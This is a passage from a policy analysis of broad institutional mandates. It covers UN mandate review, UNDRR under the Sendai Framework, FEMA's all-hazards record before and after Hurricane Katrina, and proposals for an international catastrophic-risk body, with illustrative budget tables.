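Many poorer countries suspect that pruning mandates will mean cutting work they value. Every country has one vote in the Assembly, and developing countries hold about two-thirds of the seats. They have used those votes to put trade preferences, development finance and help for the poorest countries on the UN's agenda. They have much less influence over the budgets of programs that depend on donors. Losing a resolution would deprive them of one of the few claims on the UN that they could win without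 money.

Developing countries can vote down an open attempt to abolish such a mandate. The greater danger is that donors decline to fund a task, the responsible office stops working on it, and a later review lists it as inactive. According to a United Nations transcript of the 26 June meeting, Nepal, speaking for the 44 least developed countries, said that "inadequate resourcing should trigger a resourcing response, not a retirement decision". It also wanted any savings to go to development work.

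Human rights work faces a similar risk, and here the pressure may come from governments that the work embarrasses. *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026), by the human rights group ISHR, links a 2025 resolution meant to make a committee's workload manageable to cuts in independent experts' reporting to the Assembly. Russia, which voted against resolution 80/251, suggested testing the new criteria first on human rights mandates because it considers duplication there widespread. Some of these mandates may well overlap, but the people they protect have no vote in the Assembly.

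Yet small states are also among the strongest supporters of streamlining. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states with the backing of more than 50 countries, said the volume of mandates disproportionately burdens small delegations. A mission with four diplomats cannot follow dozens of negotiations at once, so a crowded agenda favors countries with large staffs. In July Timor-Leste, one of the least developed countries, supported a statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, which wanted those countries' priorities fully preserved. It also called for regular reviews. These positions are compatible, since a country can want fewer reports and meetings without wanting less help.

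The objection is therefore strongest against retiring mandates that lack money, and much weaker against merging reports. Algeria proposed checking whether a mandate is unfinished because of a political stalemate or a shortage of funds, which would help to separate the two cases. Governments could soon apply this test to a list of mandates that appear inactive, duplicative or complete, which the Secretary-General is due to give them by the end of December 2026. If the list also shows why each inactive mandate stalled, governments could retire the finished ones and argue openly about whether to pay for the rest.

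## Two bodies already charged with all hazards: UNDRR and FEMA

A long list of mandates does less harm if the same people and equipment can serve most of them. Emergency managers believe this is true of their work. A city needs evacuation routes, shelters, radios and a clear chain of command whether it faces a flood, a chemical leak or a bomb, so emergency managers usually want one agency to prepare for all hazards.

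The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) is the closest thing to an international all-hazards body. It has a very wide scope, little money and no power over governments. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is a national agency, but it has large budgets and a long record of responding to disasters. Its mandate changed sharply in 2003, two years before its worst failure.

### What the Sendai Framework added

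The UN created UNDRR in 1999. From 2005 the office promoted the Hyogo Framework, which PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* describes as a ten-year plan, adopted by 168 governments, to make the world safer from natural hazards. In March 2015, governments meeting in Sendai, Japan, agreed on a successor with a wider scope. The UN General Assembly's *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2015) covers disasters of any size, frequency or speed, whether natural or man-made, and names environmental, technological and biological hazards. On its face, that includes reactor accidents and pandemics.

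The Hyogo Framework's definition of a hazard already included biological and technological hazards, so the Sendai text mainly gave them more prominence. Governments also set limits by leaving climate change issues to the UN's climate convention and giving each state the primary responsibility for reducing its own risks. Definitions that the General Assembly endorsed in 2017 exclude armed conflict, and therefore nuclear war, from man-made hazards.

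In 2019 UNDRR and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, asked experts to list every hazard relevant to the framework. According to *UNDRR/ISC Hazard Information Profiles Updated*, the 2021 list had just over 300 hazards in eight groups, ranging from weather and geology to society and objects from space. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) reorganized the list and cut it to 281. The 2021 version included armed conflict, even though governments had kept it out of the framework, so listing a hazard does not give UNDRR authority to work on it. The list is useful mostly for its standard definitions. According to WMO's *From heatwaves to cyber threats*, these make possible a new system for tracking disaster losses, which UNDRR runs with the UN's development and weather agencies.

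### Whether the wider scope changed UNDRR's work

In 2019 the UN Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates UN agencies, described UNDRR's role as coordinating and setting norms. UNDRR issues guidance and runs an online platform where governments report their progress. It can't inspect a laboratory, order an evacuation or send rescue teams. It spends tens of millions of dollars a year, nearly all of it from voluntary contributions, and has a staff in the low hundreds. A budget of $50 million, split equally among the 281 hazards, would come to less than $180,000 each.

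UNDRR does not divide its money like that, and the framework's seven targets give it little reason to favor rare, extreme hazards. Four concern deaths, people affected, economic losses and damage to infrastructure. The other three concern national and local strategies, aid to developing countries, and early warning systems. The target for deaths is a lower average death rate in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015.

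Averages over a decade are a poor guide to catastrophes that may not happen for centuries. Disasters killed more than 700,000 people in the ten years before Sendai. Suppose that some other hazard has a 1 per cent chance per decade of killing 100 million people. Its expected toll is 1 million deaths per decade, more than the recorded disasters caused. A program that halved the chance would save an expected 500,000 lives per decade, but in 99 decades out of 100 the catastrophe would not have happened even without the program, which would then have no visible effect on the target. Better flood warnings would reduce recorded deaths within a few years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that an office judged on such figures will neglect the rare hazard.

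Governments completed a midterm review of the framework in 2023. In the declaration they adopted that May, they called progress uneven and too slow. UNDRR also published a study on existential risk and rapid technological change for the review, so the wider scope led to at least some research on extreme hazards. But the targets stayed the same, and UNDRR gained no new powers from the study.

COVID-19 had already shown that the scope meant little in practice. The Sendai Framework listed pandemics among the causes of disaster risk in 2015, but during COVID-19 governments turned to the WHO and their own health ministries, while UNDRR mostly offered advice. No government had given UNDRR the job of managing a pandemic or the means to do it, so it would be unfair to call this a failure.

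The wider scope therefore seems to have led to little actual work on rare, extreme hazards. The evidence is thin, because governments report by target and their reports do not show how UNDRR divides its staff time among hazards. UNDRR's record also does not show that covering every hazard makes an organization ineffective, because an office with its budget and powers could not have done much about pandemics even if they had been its only subject.

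### One set of capacities for many hazards

President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining several federal offices, including the one that prepared civilians for nuclear war. According to *A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee's 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina, one of the main reasons was to link preparedness, response and mitigation (lasting measures to reduce damage, such as stricter building codes). Emergency managers treat these three and recovery as a single cycle. The people who plan and train for a disaster should also respond to it, so that they learn from their mistakes.

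The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested the idea behind this all-hazards approach in *Homeland Security* (2005). It examined 36 capabilities that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted police, fire and medical services to have, and assessed which would help in both terrorist attacks and other disasters.

| Kind of work | Capabilities | Useful for all hazards |
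|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 5 | 4 |
| Response | 21 | 21 |
| Recovery | 3 | 3 |
| Common to all four | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 30 |

Rescuers search a collapsed building in much the same way after an earthquake or a bombing. Emergency services broadly agreed with GAO's analysis. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other disasters, although GAO did not choose the departments at random.

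The count of 30 depends partly on how DHS drew up its list. DHS combined the response to weapons of mass destruction with the response to ordinary chemical spills, so GAO had to count them as one shared capability, even though a fire crew that can clean up after a tanker crash is not ready for a nerve gas attack on a subway. The list also gives every capability equal weight and does not include how much of each a disaster would require.

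None of the prevention capabilities could be shared across hazards. Stopping a terrorist attack, for example, takes intelligence work that is no use against a hurricane. The case for an all-hazards body is therefore strong for response and recovery but much weaker for preventing disasters that people cause.

### FEMA inside Homeland Security

In early 2001 a national commission proposed a homeland security agency built around FEMA. After the attacks of September 11, Congress created a much larger department out of 22 agencies. FEMA joined it in March 2003, and its director, who had reported to the president, became one of several under secretaries.

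The all-hazards approach survived in official policy. Presidential directives in 2003 required DHS to prepare for every kind of emergency, though with special emphasis on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks.

FEMA was meanwhile losing control of preparedness. President George W. Bush had wanted FEMA to handle all preparedness for terrorism, but Congress gave much of it to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had closer ties to the police. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, moved most grants for state and local governments to that office too. In the summer of 2005 his successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that a new directorate would take over FEMA's remaining preparedness work. Chertoff argued that this would let FEMA concentrate on response and recovery. The national association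 of fire chiefs supported the plan, while state emergency managers warned that it would separate planning from response.

FEMA therefore had a narrower mandate by 2005 than in the 1990s. It still had to respond to every hazard, but it had lost most of one function. Its parent department now had the broad mandate with competing priorities.

Most of the new grant money went to preparing for terrorism. In fiscal year 2005 Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to the three largest grant programs for emergency services, all aimed at terrorism, and about $960 million to all-hazards programs. The two biggest terrorism programs had together received only $130 million in 2001. All-hazards grants also grew over the period, but their share of the total fell. Of the 39 departments that answered GAO's question, 31 disagreed that DHS's grants, training and exercises were focused on all hazards.

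*A Failure of Initiative* describes the practical effects. New Orleans asked to spend grant money on cheap aluminum boats for flood rescues but was turned down. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and federal rules required nearly all of them to involve terrorism. DHS officials replied that cities could buy anything that was also useful in an attack, and that grants in 2004 had paid for $925 million of communications equipment. This reply is fair for radios, but it does not address the need for boats in a city below sea level.

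### Rival explanations for Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana and Mississippi on 29 August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed and much of the city flooded. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) reported 1,326 deaths and more than 700,000 people displaced. It found that much of the criticism of FEMA's slow response was justified.

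Many observers blamed the department's focus on terrorism, a view that Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute (2006) described and then questioned. The inspector general agreed that terrorism had overshadowed natural hazards. In April 2005, four months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, the president of the state emergency managers' association, told Congress that FEMA had coped with the 2004 hurricanes thanks to programs from earlier years. He warned that the response would fail if the same storms came five years later.

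But it isn't clear that FEMA would have been better prepared outside DHS. Congress would still have spent heavily on counterterrorism after September 11, probably through the Justice Department, and the rules against buying boats might have been just as strict. The merger better explains why FEMA lost influence over how states prepared.

Shortages of staff and money explain the slow federal response more directly. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent positions, about 500 of them vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. It had once kept a hand-picked national response team of about 125 people who trained together. Funding for such teams ran out after 2002, and by 2004 they had stopped training and lost their dedicated communications equipment. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter in a Senate committee's 2006 report, adds that DHS refused FEMA's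 request for $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal year 2004.

Officials disagreed about how far the merger caused these shortages. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said that DHS had taken 14.8 per cent of FEMA's discretionary budget. DHS officials replied that most of this money had paid for shared services or had moved elsewhere with the work it funded, though the department's finance chief conceded that $25 million had come out of FEMA's base budget. Many experienced staff were also close to retirement. According to additional views published with the Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown had told the White House several times that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe. Brown had an obvious interest in saying so afterwards, but FEMA's senior field officials had warned him in a 2004 memo that the response teams were not ready.

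FEMA's earlier history suggests that leadership mattered a great deal. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, FEMA was still independent, and it made some of the mistakes it repeated in 2005. A review called it "a patient in triage" and suggested abolishing it if it could not be reformed. President Bill Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, and later studies found large improvements. FEMA covered all hazards before and after Witt took over, so its broad mandate cannot explain the change. By contrast, Brown and most of his senior aides had little or no experience of emergency management before they joined FEMA.

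State and local officials also made serious mistakes. The House Select Committee's *Executive Summary of Findings* criticized Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans for waiting until 19 hours before landfall to order everyone out of the city. FEMA had no power to order an evacuation. The inspector general found that the new command system worked better in Mississippi and Alabama, where FEMA and state staff ran it together. This points to differences between states, although only New Orleans had to cope with collapsed levees.

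Finally, Katrina may have been too big for FEMA. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that FEMA had never had the resources or authority for a disaster on this scale, even as an independent agency. The aid figures partly support this. In about a month FEMA paid more than $1.6 billion in emergency grants to some 803,000 applicants, compared with $51 million to 95,000 applicants after the four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004. It managed this partly by dropping most of its eligibility checks.

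Staff shortages and weak leadership probably slowed the federal response most, while the late evacuation and the levees were outside FEMA's control. The focus on terrorism made matters worse, mainly by shaping what states and cities were ready for. This shows that an all-hazards policy does little to protect preparation for ordinary hazards when a frightening new one dominates the budget, though it doesn't show that one agency cannot prepare for both floods and bombings.

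### FEMA after the 2006 reform

Members of Congress disagreed about where FEMA belonged. GAO describes some bills that would have made it independent again and others that would have kept it in DHS with more authority. The Senate committee wanted to dissolve it and create a new agency inside the department, according to American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, passed in October 2006, kept FEMA in DHS but returned most preparedness work to it. The act also limited the secretary's power to take functions away from FEMA, required the agency's head to have emergency management experience, and made the head the president's main adviser on the subject.

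FEMA's results have varied since then, though its mandate has stayed broad. It moved quickly when Hurricane Sandy struck the Northeast in 2012. After Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico in 2017, it ran short of supplies and qualified staff, as it later acknowledged. In March 2020 it took over coordination of the federal response to COVID-19, and in 2021 it helped to run mass vaccination sites. Its logistics and emergency funding were useful, but it depended on health agencies for the medical decisions. This fits GAO's finding that most response work is the same across hazards.

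By 2026 FEMA was again short of staff. *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (Frank, 2026) reports that its staff fell 22 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300. That total includes temporary workers, so it is not comparable with the 2,500 permanent positions of 2005. GAO warned that staffing could become critically low. In August the Senate confirmed Cameron Hamilton as FEMA's first permanent head in more than a year.

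A council appointed by President Trump recommended in May that FEMA pay out money faster but help only after the most damaging disasters. This would limit FEMA's work by the size of the disaster but leave the range of hazards unchanged. According to an analysis reported in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, the plan would shift costs to states and survivors. At a House hearing on 19 November, Hamilton said that FEMA "must be reformed" but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026).

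The argument about FEMA's place in government has also returned. *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog* (Recamara, 2026) describes a bill that would take FEMA out of DHS. A House committee approved the bill in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026, according to *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026). Independence might stop other parts of DHS from drawing on FEMA's budget, but FEMA's record after Hurricane Andrew suggests that it would still need good leaders and enough trained staff.

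### What FEMA can show about an international body

FEMA's experience is good evidence on practical questions, such as whether the same shelters and supply lines can serve different hazards. The answer depends mostly on the work itself, so it should be similar for an international organization. FEMA's history also shows that a body can keep all hazards in its official mandate while most of the new money goes to one of them. The same could easily happen to an international body that depends on a few donors.

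FEMA normally supports governors, who lead the response, much as the Sendai Framework leaves the main responsibility with national governments. But Congress can tax the whole country to pay for a disaster in one state, and the president can send federal troops. An international body has to ask its members for money and usually needs a government's permission to enter the country. FEMA's successes are therefore weaker evidence for an international all-hazards body than they first appear, because they relied on powers that governments are unlikely to grant such a body.

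FEMA also gets regular practice, because the United States has dozens of major disasters a year. Even so, it neglected planning for the largest ones. An international body that dealt only with global catastrophes would get far less practice and have more trouble keeping its staff ready.

FEMA also answers to one national government, which can set the agency's priorities quickly but can also misuse that power. Frank reports that in July 2026 Trump denied disaster aid to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements. A single leader would have less influence over an international body, but its members would first have to agree on which hazards to prioritize.

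## Proposals for a single catastrophic-risk body, tested against the evidence

Most of the published proposals would create something smaller than an international version of FEMA, such as a panel that writes reports or a procedure for calling leaders together in a crisis. The proposals also differ in the disasters they cover. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024), first published in 2020 by CSER, a Cambridge research centre, counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's people, or more than 800 million today. The UN's proposed Emergency Platform would deal with "complex global shocks", which the UN says include the 2022 surge in living costs.

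### What each proposal would create

The most limited job proposed for a single body is to assess risks. *The intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, outlines a panel that borrows from the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change. Volunteer experts would review existing research on anything that could end civilization or the human species, including nuclear weapons, pandemics, supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence. A second group would study questions common to several hazards, such as forecasting and resilient infrastructure. The panel would recommend policies but have no power to carry them out. The essay predicts that the panel would be cheap and gives the IPCC's budget, about $4.5 million a year, as a guide.

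The Emergency Platform would be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and charities in any type of crisis. António Guterres proposed it in 2021 and added details in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). The Secretary-General would decide when to activate it, after consulting others, and whether to extend it. Guterres wrote that it would not be "a new permanent or standing body or institution". The nearest precedent was a group on food, energy and finance that he convened in April 2022.

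In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, governments promised only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities". They did not give the Secretary-General the standing power to convene that Guterres had requested. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials have since set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper that maps existing mechanisms, and they planned to consult governments in late 2025. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, noted after a February 2026 briefing on the Pact's progress that governments will review the whole Pact in 2028.

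The Global Resilience Council, by contrast, would be a standing body. *A Global Resilience Council as a "UN Security Council" for Human Security* (Kostakos and Gleckman, 2022) proposes a counterpart to the Security Council for non-military crises such as climate change and pandemics, so preventing nuclear war would be outside its remit. The council would coordinate existing agencies. In a submission for the Pact, their foundation, FOGGS, explained that governments would take the final decisions but include other groups in the work. Kostakos has also described a larger role, calling in Katoikos' *A Global Resilience Council* for a body with "the ultimate responsibility of ensuring human resilience at global level".

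Rhodes and Kemp are more cautious about coordination. They found that no central body has the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. But in their recommendations, reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, they first call for research into whether acting on one risk could make another worse. If it could, they think a coordination body for the whole UN system "could be a useful resource".

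Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, comes closest to proposing a body with power over states. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) lists more than 50 policy and research ideas, most of them about single hazards, but recommends only exploring options for new international institutions. Ord went further in a later essay for the UN Development Programme, reprinted in the blog post *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*. The essay describes an institution for "existential security", meaning a lasting low risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. The institution would need expert forecasters, the trust of many nations and a strong ability to coordinate them, and governments would have to give up some sovereignty. Ord compares designing it to writing a constitution, but offers only broad outlines and accepts that governments do not yet support the idea enough.

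Some authors call for more international action without proposing a single body. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched UN documents and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war. They want the UN to address neglected threats, such as synthetic biology and supervolcanoes, much as it already addresses nuclear war and asteroids. Each of these existing efforts deals with one hazard, so the argument supports new specialist bodies at least as well as a general one.

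The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) argues that governments cannot manage these risks in "isolated silos". Yet the ideas it highlights, including a Global Climate and Nature Council and a UN commissioner for future generations, are partial. A Global Governance Forum review concluded from the report that no single institution can address the risks.

| Proposal | Main job | Hazards | One standing body? |
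|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Assess risks | Threats to civilization or human survival | Yes |
| Emergency Platform | Convene states and others | Any global shock | No |
| Global Resilience Council | Coordinate agencies | Non-military crises | Yes |
| Rhodes and Kemp | Coordinate agencies | Global catastrophic risks | Only if action on some risks worsens others |
| Ord's institution | Forecast and coordinate, perhaps regulate | Existential risks | Yes, in outline |
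| Boyd and Wilson | Press the UN to act | Neglected existential risks | No |

None of these proposals is a detailed plan for one agency that would set rules, inspect states and run emergency operations for every hazard. Critics of broad mandates would object most to such an agency, but so far it exists mainly as a possible later stage of Ord's institution or the Global Resilience Council.

### The case for one body

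Some catastrophic hazards have no global organization responsible for managing them. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand. Governments have built a UN-linked warning system for asteroids, but no global organization has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, even though super-eruptions are more than ten times as likely. Countries also lack a shared standard scale for volcano alerts. A panel that compared hazards on the same terms would make this imbalance obvious. This is a good argument for having someone review all hazards, but a small volcano agency could then fill the gap.

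A general body would have more to do where different catastrophes have the same consequences. A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could each put enough dust or soot into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun and ruin harvests around the world. Nuclear weapons treaties are meant to prevent war and do little about the famine that could follow. A single plan for feeding people without normal harvests would apply in all three cases.

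Separate agencies would probably undervalue such a plan. Suppose that the yearly chance of a food-destroying catastrophe is 1 in 17,000 from an eruption, 1 in 300,000 from an asteroid and, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. A volcano agency would weigh the plan's cost against the eruption risk alone, while a body responsible for all three hazards would weigh it against a combined chance of about 1 in 940, which is about 18 times as high. But an existing food agency could also take responsibility for the plan if governments told it to prepare for lost harvests from any cause.

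Risks can also interact. FOGGS's *Global Resilience Council* (2021) blames the world's fragmented approach on the specialized agencies that governments created after the Second World War. The Global Challenges Foundation's report warns that nuclear weapons increasingly depend on computer networks and satellites. An agency concerned only with warheads might not anticipate, for example, that an attack on a warning satellite could look like the start of a nuclear strike. Measures against one hazard can create another. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and a war interrupted the spraying, temperatures could rise very quickly.

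Interactions between risks are a strong reason to share analysis, but a weaker reason to have one body manage all the risks. They also have no natural limit. Poverty makes pandemics worse and debt makes states fragile, so a body responsible for everything that affects catastrophic risk could end up with a mandate as loose as the World Bank's mission to end poverty. The plan for an expert panel guards against this by excluding poverty, inequality, education and general health, except where they make a catastrophe more likely.

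### What specialist bodies do better

The asteroid system had its first real test on 29 January 2025, when a network of observatories told the UN's space office that asteroid 2024 YR4, between 40 and 90 metres wide, had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The agreed threshold for a warning was 1 per cent, so the office notified every UN member state. A group of 20 space agencies met to consider a mission to deflect the asteroid and decided it was too early to plan one. The estimated chance peaked at 3.1 per cent, and by 24 February better observations had reduced it to 0.004 per cent.

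The system worked as intended, although it never had to deflect anything, and an asteroid of that size would have devastated a region rather than the world. It had advantages that few other hazards offer: scientists could calculate a probability from public data, everybody wanted the same outcome, and no government was to blame. Unlike the asteroid system, the Emergency Platform would have no numerical trigger. The Secretary-General would weigh a crisis's severity, reach and complexity, and whether existing bodies could cope. A general body could not copy the asteroid rules, because nobody can calculate the chance of an engineered pandemic in the same way.

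The asteroid system is much weaker at dealing with the aftermath of an impact. Rhodes and Kemp found that this would depend on general disaster arrangements, which they consider inadequate. FEMA's work is divided similarly, since most response capabilities serve every hazard while prevention is specific to each.

Weapons inspections show how far prevention depends on what states will accept. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote their study, the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million a year and the right to inspect. The treaty against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no inspections, because talks on a system of checks had failed in the early 2000s. Putting both treaties under one catastrophic-risk body might save on legal and office costs, but it would not persuade governments to open their laboratories. One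 of the most concrete proposals in *The Precipice* would instead strengthen the biological weapons treaty itself, by raising its budget from $1.4 million to $80 million and giving it power to investigate.

Separate bodies also limit political damage. When the United States left the WHO, it did not have to leave the asteroid network. A government that quit an all-hazards body over its pandemic advice would also lose its say on every other hazard, and the body would lose that government's money and data. But in a single body, a country worried about famine might accept stricter laboratory rules in return for guaranteed access to food, though none of the proposals relies on such deals.

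### Many hazards or many functions

A catastrophic-risk body could be broad in two ways. It could do one job for many hazards, as the expert panel would, or many jobs for one hazard, as the WHO does for disease. The term "all-hazards" describes only the range of hazards. A body that assessed 20 hazards might be simpler than one that assessed, regulated and responded to a single hazard.

Most of the evidence that broad mandates do harm concerns the range of functions a body performs, rather than the number of subjects it covers. Fragmented mandates hindered UN peacebuilding, conflicting goals hurt US agencies, and the WHO's careful habits weakened its response to Ebola. The evidence against adding subjects is much weaker, since neither Lall's study of ratings nor the World Bank's project record shows clear harm from it. Neither source covers a body for global catastrophes, so the safest conclusion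 is that adding hazards has not yet been shown to do harm in itself.

The number of functions matters partly because some functions conflict. A body that both assessed risks and ran emergency operations would have a reason to exaggerate the risks that brought in money for its operations. A body that inspected laboratories might soften its findings to keep a government's cooperation in an outbreak. Such conflicts are not always crippling. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades both promoted civilian nuclear technology and checked that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. But each added function brings new conflicts, whereas adding another risk to assess, such as volcanoes alongside asteroids, need not.

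A single body can also combine hazards more easily for some functions than for others. Forecasting methods, emergency communications and food plans can be used for many hazards. Inspecting a chemical plant and tracking an asteroid have almost nothing in common, even though both are forms of prevention. The evidence therefore favors broad mandates for assessing risks and dealing with consequences, and specialized ones for prevention.

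### Focus, money and accountability in each type of body

An expert panel would be unlikely to lose focus, because each report would have its own team of volunteers and no team would depend on another. With a budget near the IPCC's, it would also take little money from anyone else. Governments and scientists could check its published reports for errors. The larger danger is that governments would weaken the reports, because 90 per cent of delegates would have to approve every line of the summary for policymakers. If all 193 UN members took part, 20 could block a recommendation, so NATO's members could remove any advice on nuclear weapons they disliked.

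Readers of the essay also objected that a panel resembling the IPCC could draw these risks into the same political fights as climate change. The author replied that the IPCC had been a target of polarization rather than a cause, and that a similar panel on biodiversity, created in 2012, had avoided it. A critic answered that biodiversity has too little political importance in the United States to be a useful comparison. The critic is probably right about the comparison, but governments that resent international experts could ignore a panel much more easily than they could fight a regulator.

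The Emergency Platform would be temporary, which limits any loss of focus, but it would still compete for resources. Its initial costs would come from existing budgets, and agencies would lend it experts when their own emergency work was at its peak. Accountability would be split, since participants would report to the Secretary-General on the joint response but remain "fully accountable to their respective governing bodies" for their own mandates. If the joint response failed, each agency could say that it had done its part. The Stimson Center (2024), a research institute in Washington, said the platform's trigger, authority and resources were unsettled and saw a need to review its performance.

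How well a coordinating council worked would depend heavily on whether it controlled money. Without any, it could end up as powerless as the World Food Council. If it controlled agencies' budgets, every agency would have a reason to present its work as essential to resilience, and the council would spend much of its time judging between them. Under Kostakos's "ultimate responsibility", the council would then take the blame for a failed pandemic response, even though the WHO and national governments would still make most of the decisions.

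All three dangers would be greatest in an agency that both regulated states and responded to disasters itself. It would combine unlike functions under one budget, and governments would struggle to judge its overall performance. Its one advantage would be a single chain of command, which FEMA's experience suggests is valuable when a disaster crosses boundaries. But a global agency would lack FEMA's access to national taxes and federal troops, so it would gain little of this advantage and still have most of the problems of a broad mandate.

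### Accountability for disasters that do not happen

Like UNDRR, a catastrophic-risk body could make a rare disaster less likely and have nothing to show for it.

Governments cannot judge from outcomes alone, within any politician's career, whether their money was well spent on a catastrophic-risk body. Suppose a hazard has a 1 per cent chance per decade of causing a catastrophe, and a government thinks it equally likely that the body has halved that chance or had no effect. Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 97.5 per cent if the body works and 95.1 per cent if it does not. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the government should therefore raise its confidence that the body works from 50 per cent to only 50.6 per cent. If at least one catastrophe does occur, its confidence should fall only to about 34 per cent.

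Governments already have reasons to underspend on such work. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, treated protection from existential risk as a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it pays. A national leader who funds the work bears the full cost but gets a small share of an invisible benefit.

Without results to guide them, governments may prepare for a repeat of the latest crisis. The UN's paper on the Emergency Platform offers some evidence of this. It describes humanitarian reforms after the Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, G20 leaders' meetings after the financial crisis, and the WHO's emergencies program after Ebola. Each reform addressed the kind of event that had just happened. Likewise, most of the new American money for emergency services after September 11 went to preparing for terrorism. Responding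 to the last event is a sensible way to learn about disasters that recur, but it gives no protection against one that has not happened before.

### A $100 million budget before and after a pandemic

Suppose an all-hazards body has $100 million a year for five hazards. After a severe pandemic, member states keep the total the same but move money toward preventing another one. If a rule protects at least 60 per cent of each hazard's earlier allocation, governments can move up to $40 million. These figures are invented for illustration.

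| Hazard | Before the pandemic | After, without protected shares | After, with protected shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 30 | 70 | 58 |
| Nuclear war | 25 | 12 | 15 |
| Artificial intelligence | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| Volcanic eruptions | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Asteroids | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without protection, work on eruptions loses two-thirds of its money, although nobody learned anything about volcanoes from the pandemic. If a useful monitoring team costs at least $8 million a year, the body has to close the team. With protected shares the team survives, but work on pandemics gets $12 million less than governments wanted. That could be a real loss if the pandemic exposed dangers nobody had recognized.

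Five separate bodies would offer similar protection, because governments would have to cut each budget openly. But they would cost more to run, because each would need its own head office, and donors could still move their contributions to the pandemic agency.

Governments could avoid cutting funds for the other four hazards by paying for their new priority with new money. An extra $40 million would raise pandemic funding to $70 million and the total budget to $140 million.

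### Safeguards and what they cost

A protected share still shrinks when the total budget does. If governments cut the budget from $100 million to $80 million and reduced the protected amounts in proportion, work on eruptions would be guaranteed only $7.2 million, and the monitoring team would close after all. Guaranteeing a fixed dollar amount would be safer for the team but would shift the cuts to other work. Either rule also preserves the original division of money, which may have been a poor guess. Governments could reset the shares every five years on outside scientific advice, but rule out changes in the year after a disaster. That restriction would sometimes delay a change that the evidence supports.

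Assessed dues would weaken donors' control over which hazards get attention. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and at that rate its share of a body with a $100 million annual budget would be $22 million a year, which is small by the standards of disaster spending. The difficulty is political, because governments have been slow to raise their dues to the WHO and can refuse to pay what they owe, as the UN's arrears show. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* warns that money and political support for international organizations are declining fast. Assessed dues would also keep funding the body if it performed badly, so its work would need some outside check.

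Sunset clauses suit individual tasks better than the whole body. If a body came up for renewal every five years and had a 90 per cent chance each time, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals over 50 years. A body for rare disasters might need to last much longer than that, and it would look least useful after a long quiet period, whether or not the risk had fallen. At the UN, the more common problem is that governments tend to renew mandates out of habit. To address this, the expert panel's members would vote every five years on which working groups should exist, while the panel itself continued. The Emergency Platform would have a time limit, but the Secretary-General could extend it. Requiring a General Assembly vote for any extension would be a better check, but the platform might then lapse during a crisis because governments could not agree.

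Outside evaluators have to concentrate on what they can observe before a catastrophe. They could run surprise exercises, time how quickly a warning reaches governments, and study near misses such as the asteroid 2024 YR4. They could also test forecasts of more frequent events. If forecasters give 100 events a 10 per cent chance each, about ten should happen. However, forecasters who predict ordinary outbreaks well may not predict an unprecedented one, and a body that knows how it will be tested will prepare for those tests. Governments may also refuse to let outsiders see work on weapons. It also matters who appoints the evaluators, because those chosen by the head of the body will find it harder to recommend giving the job to somebody else.

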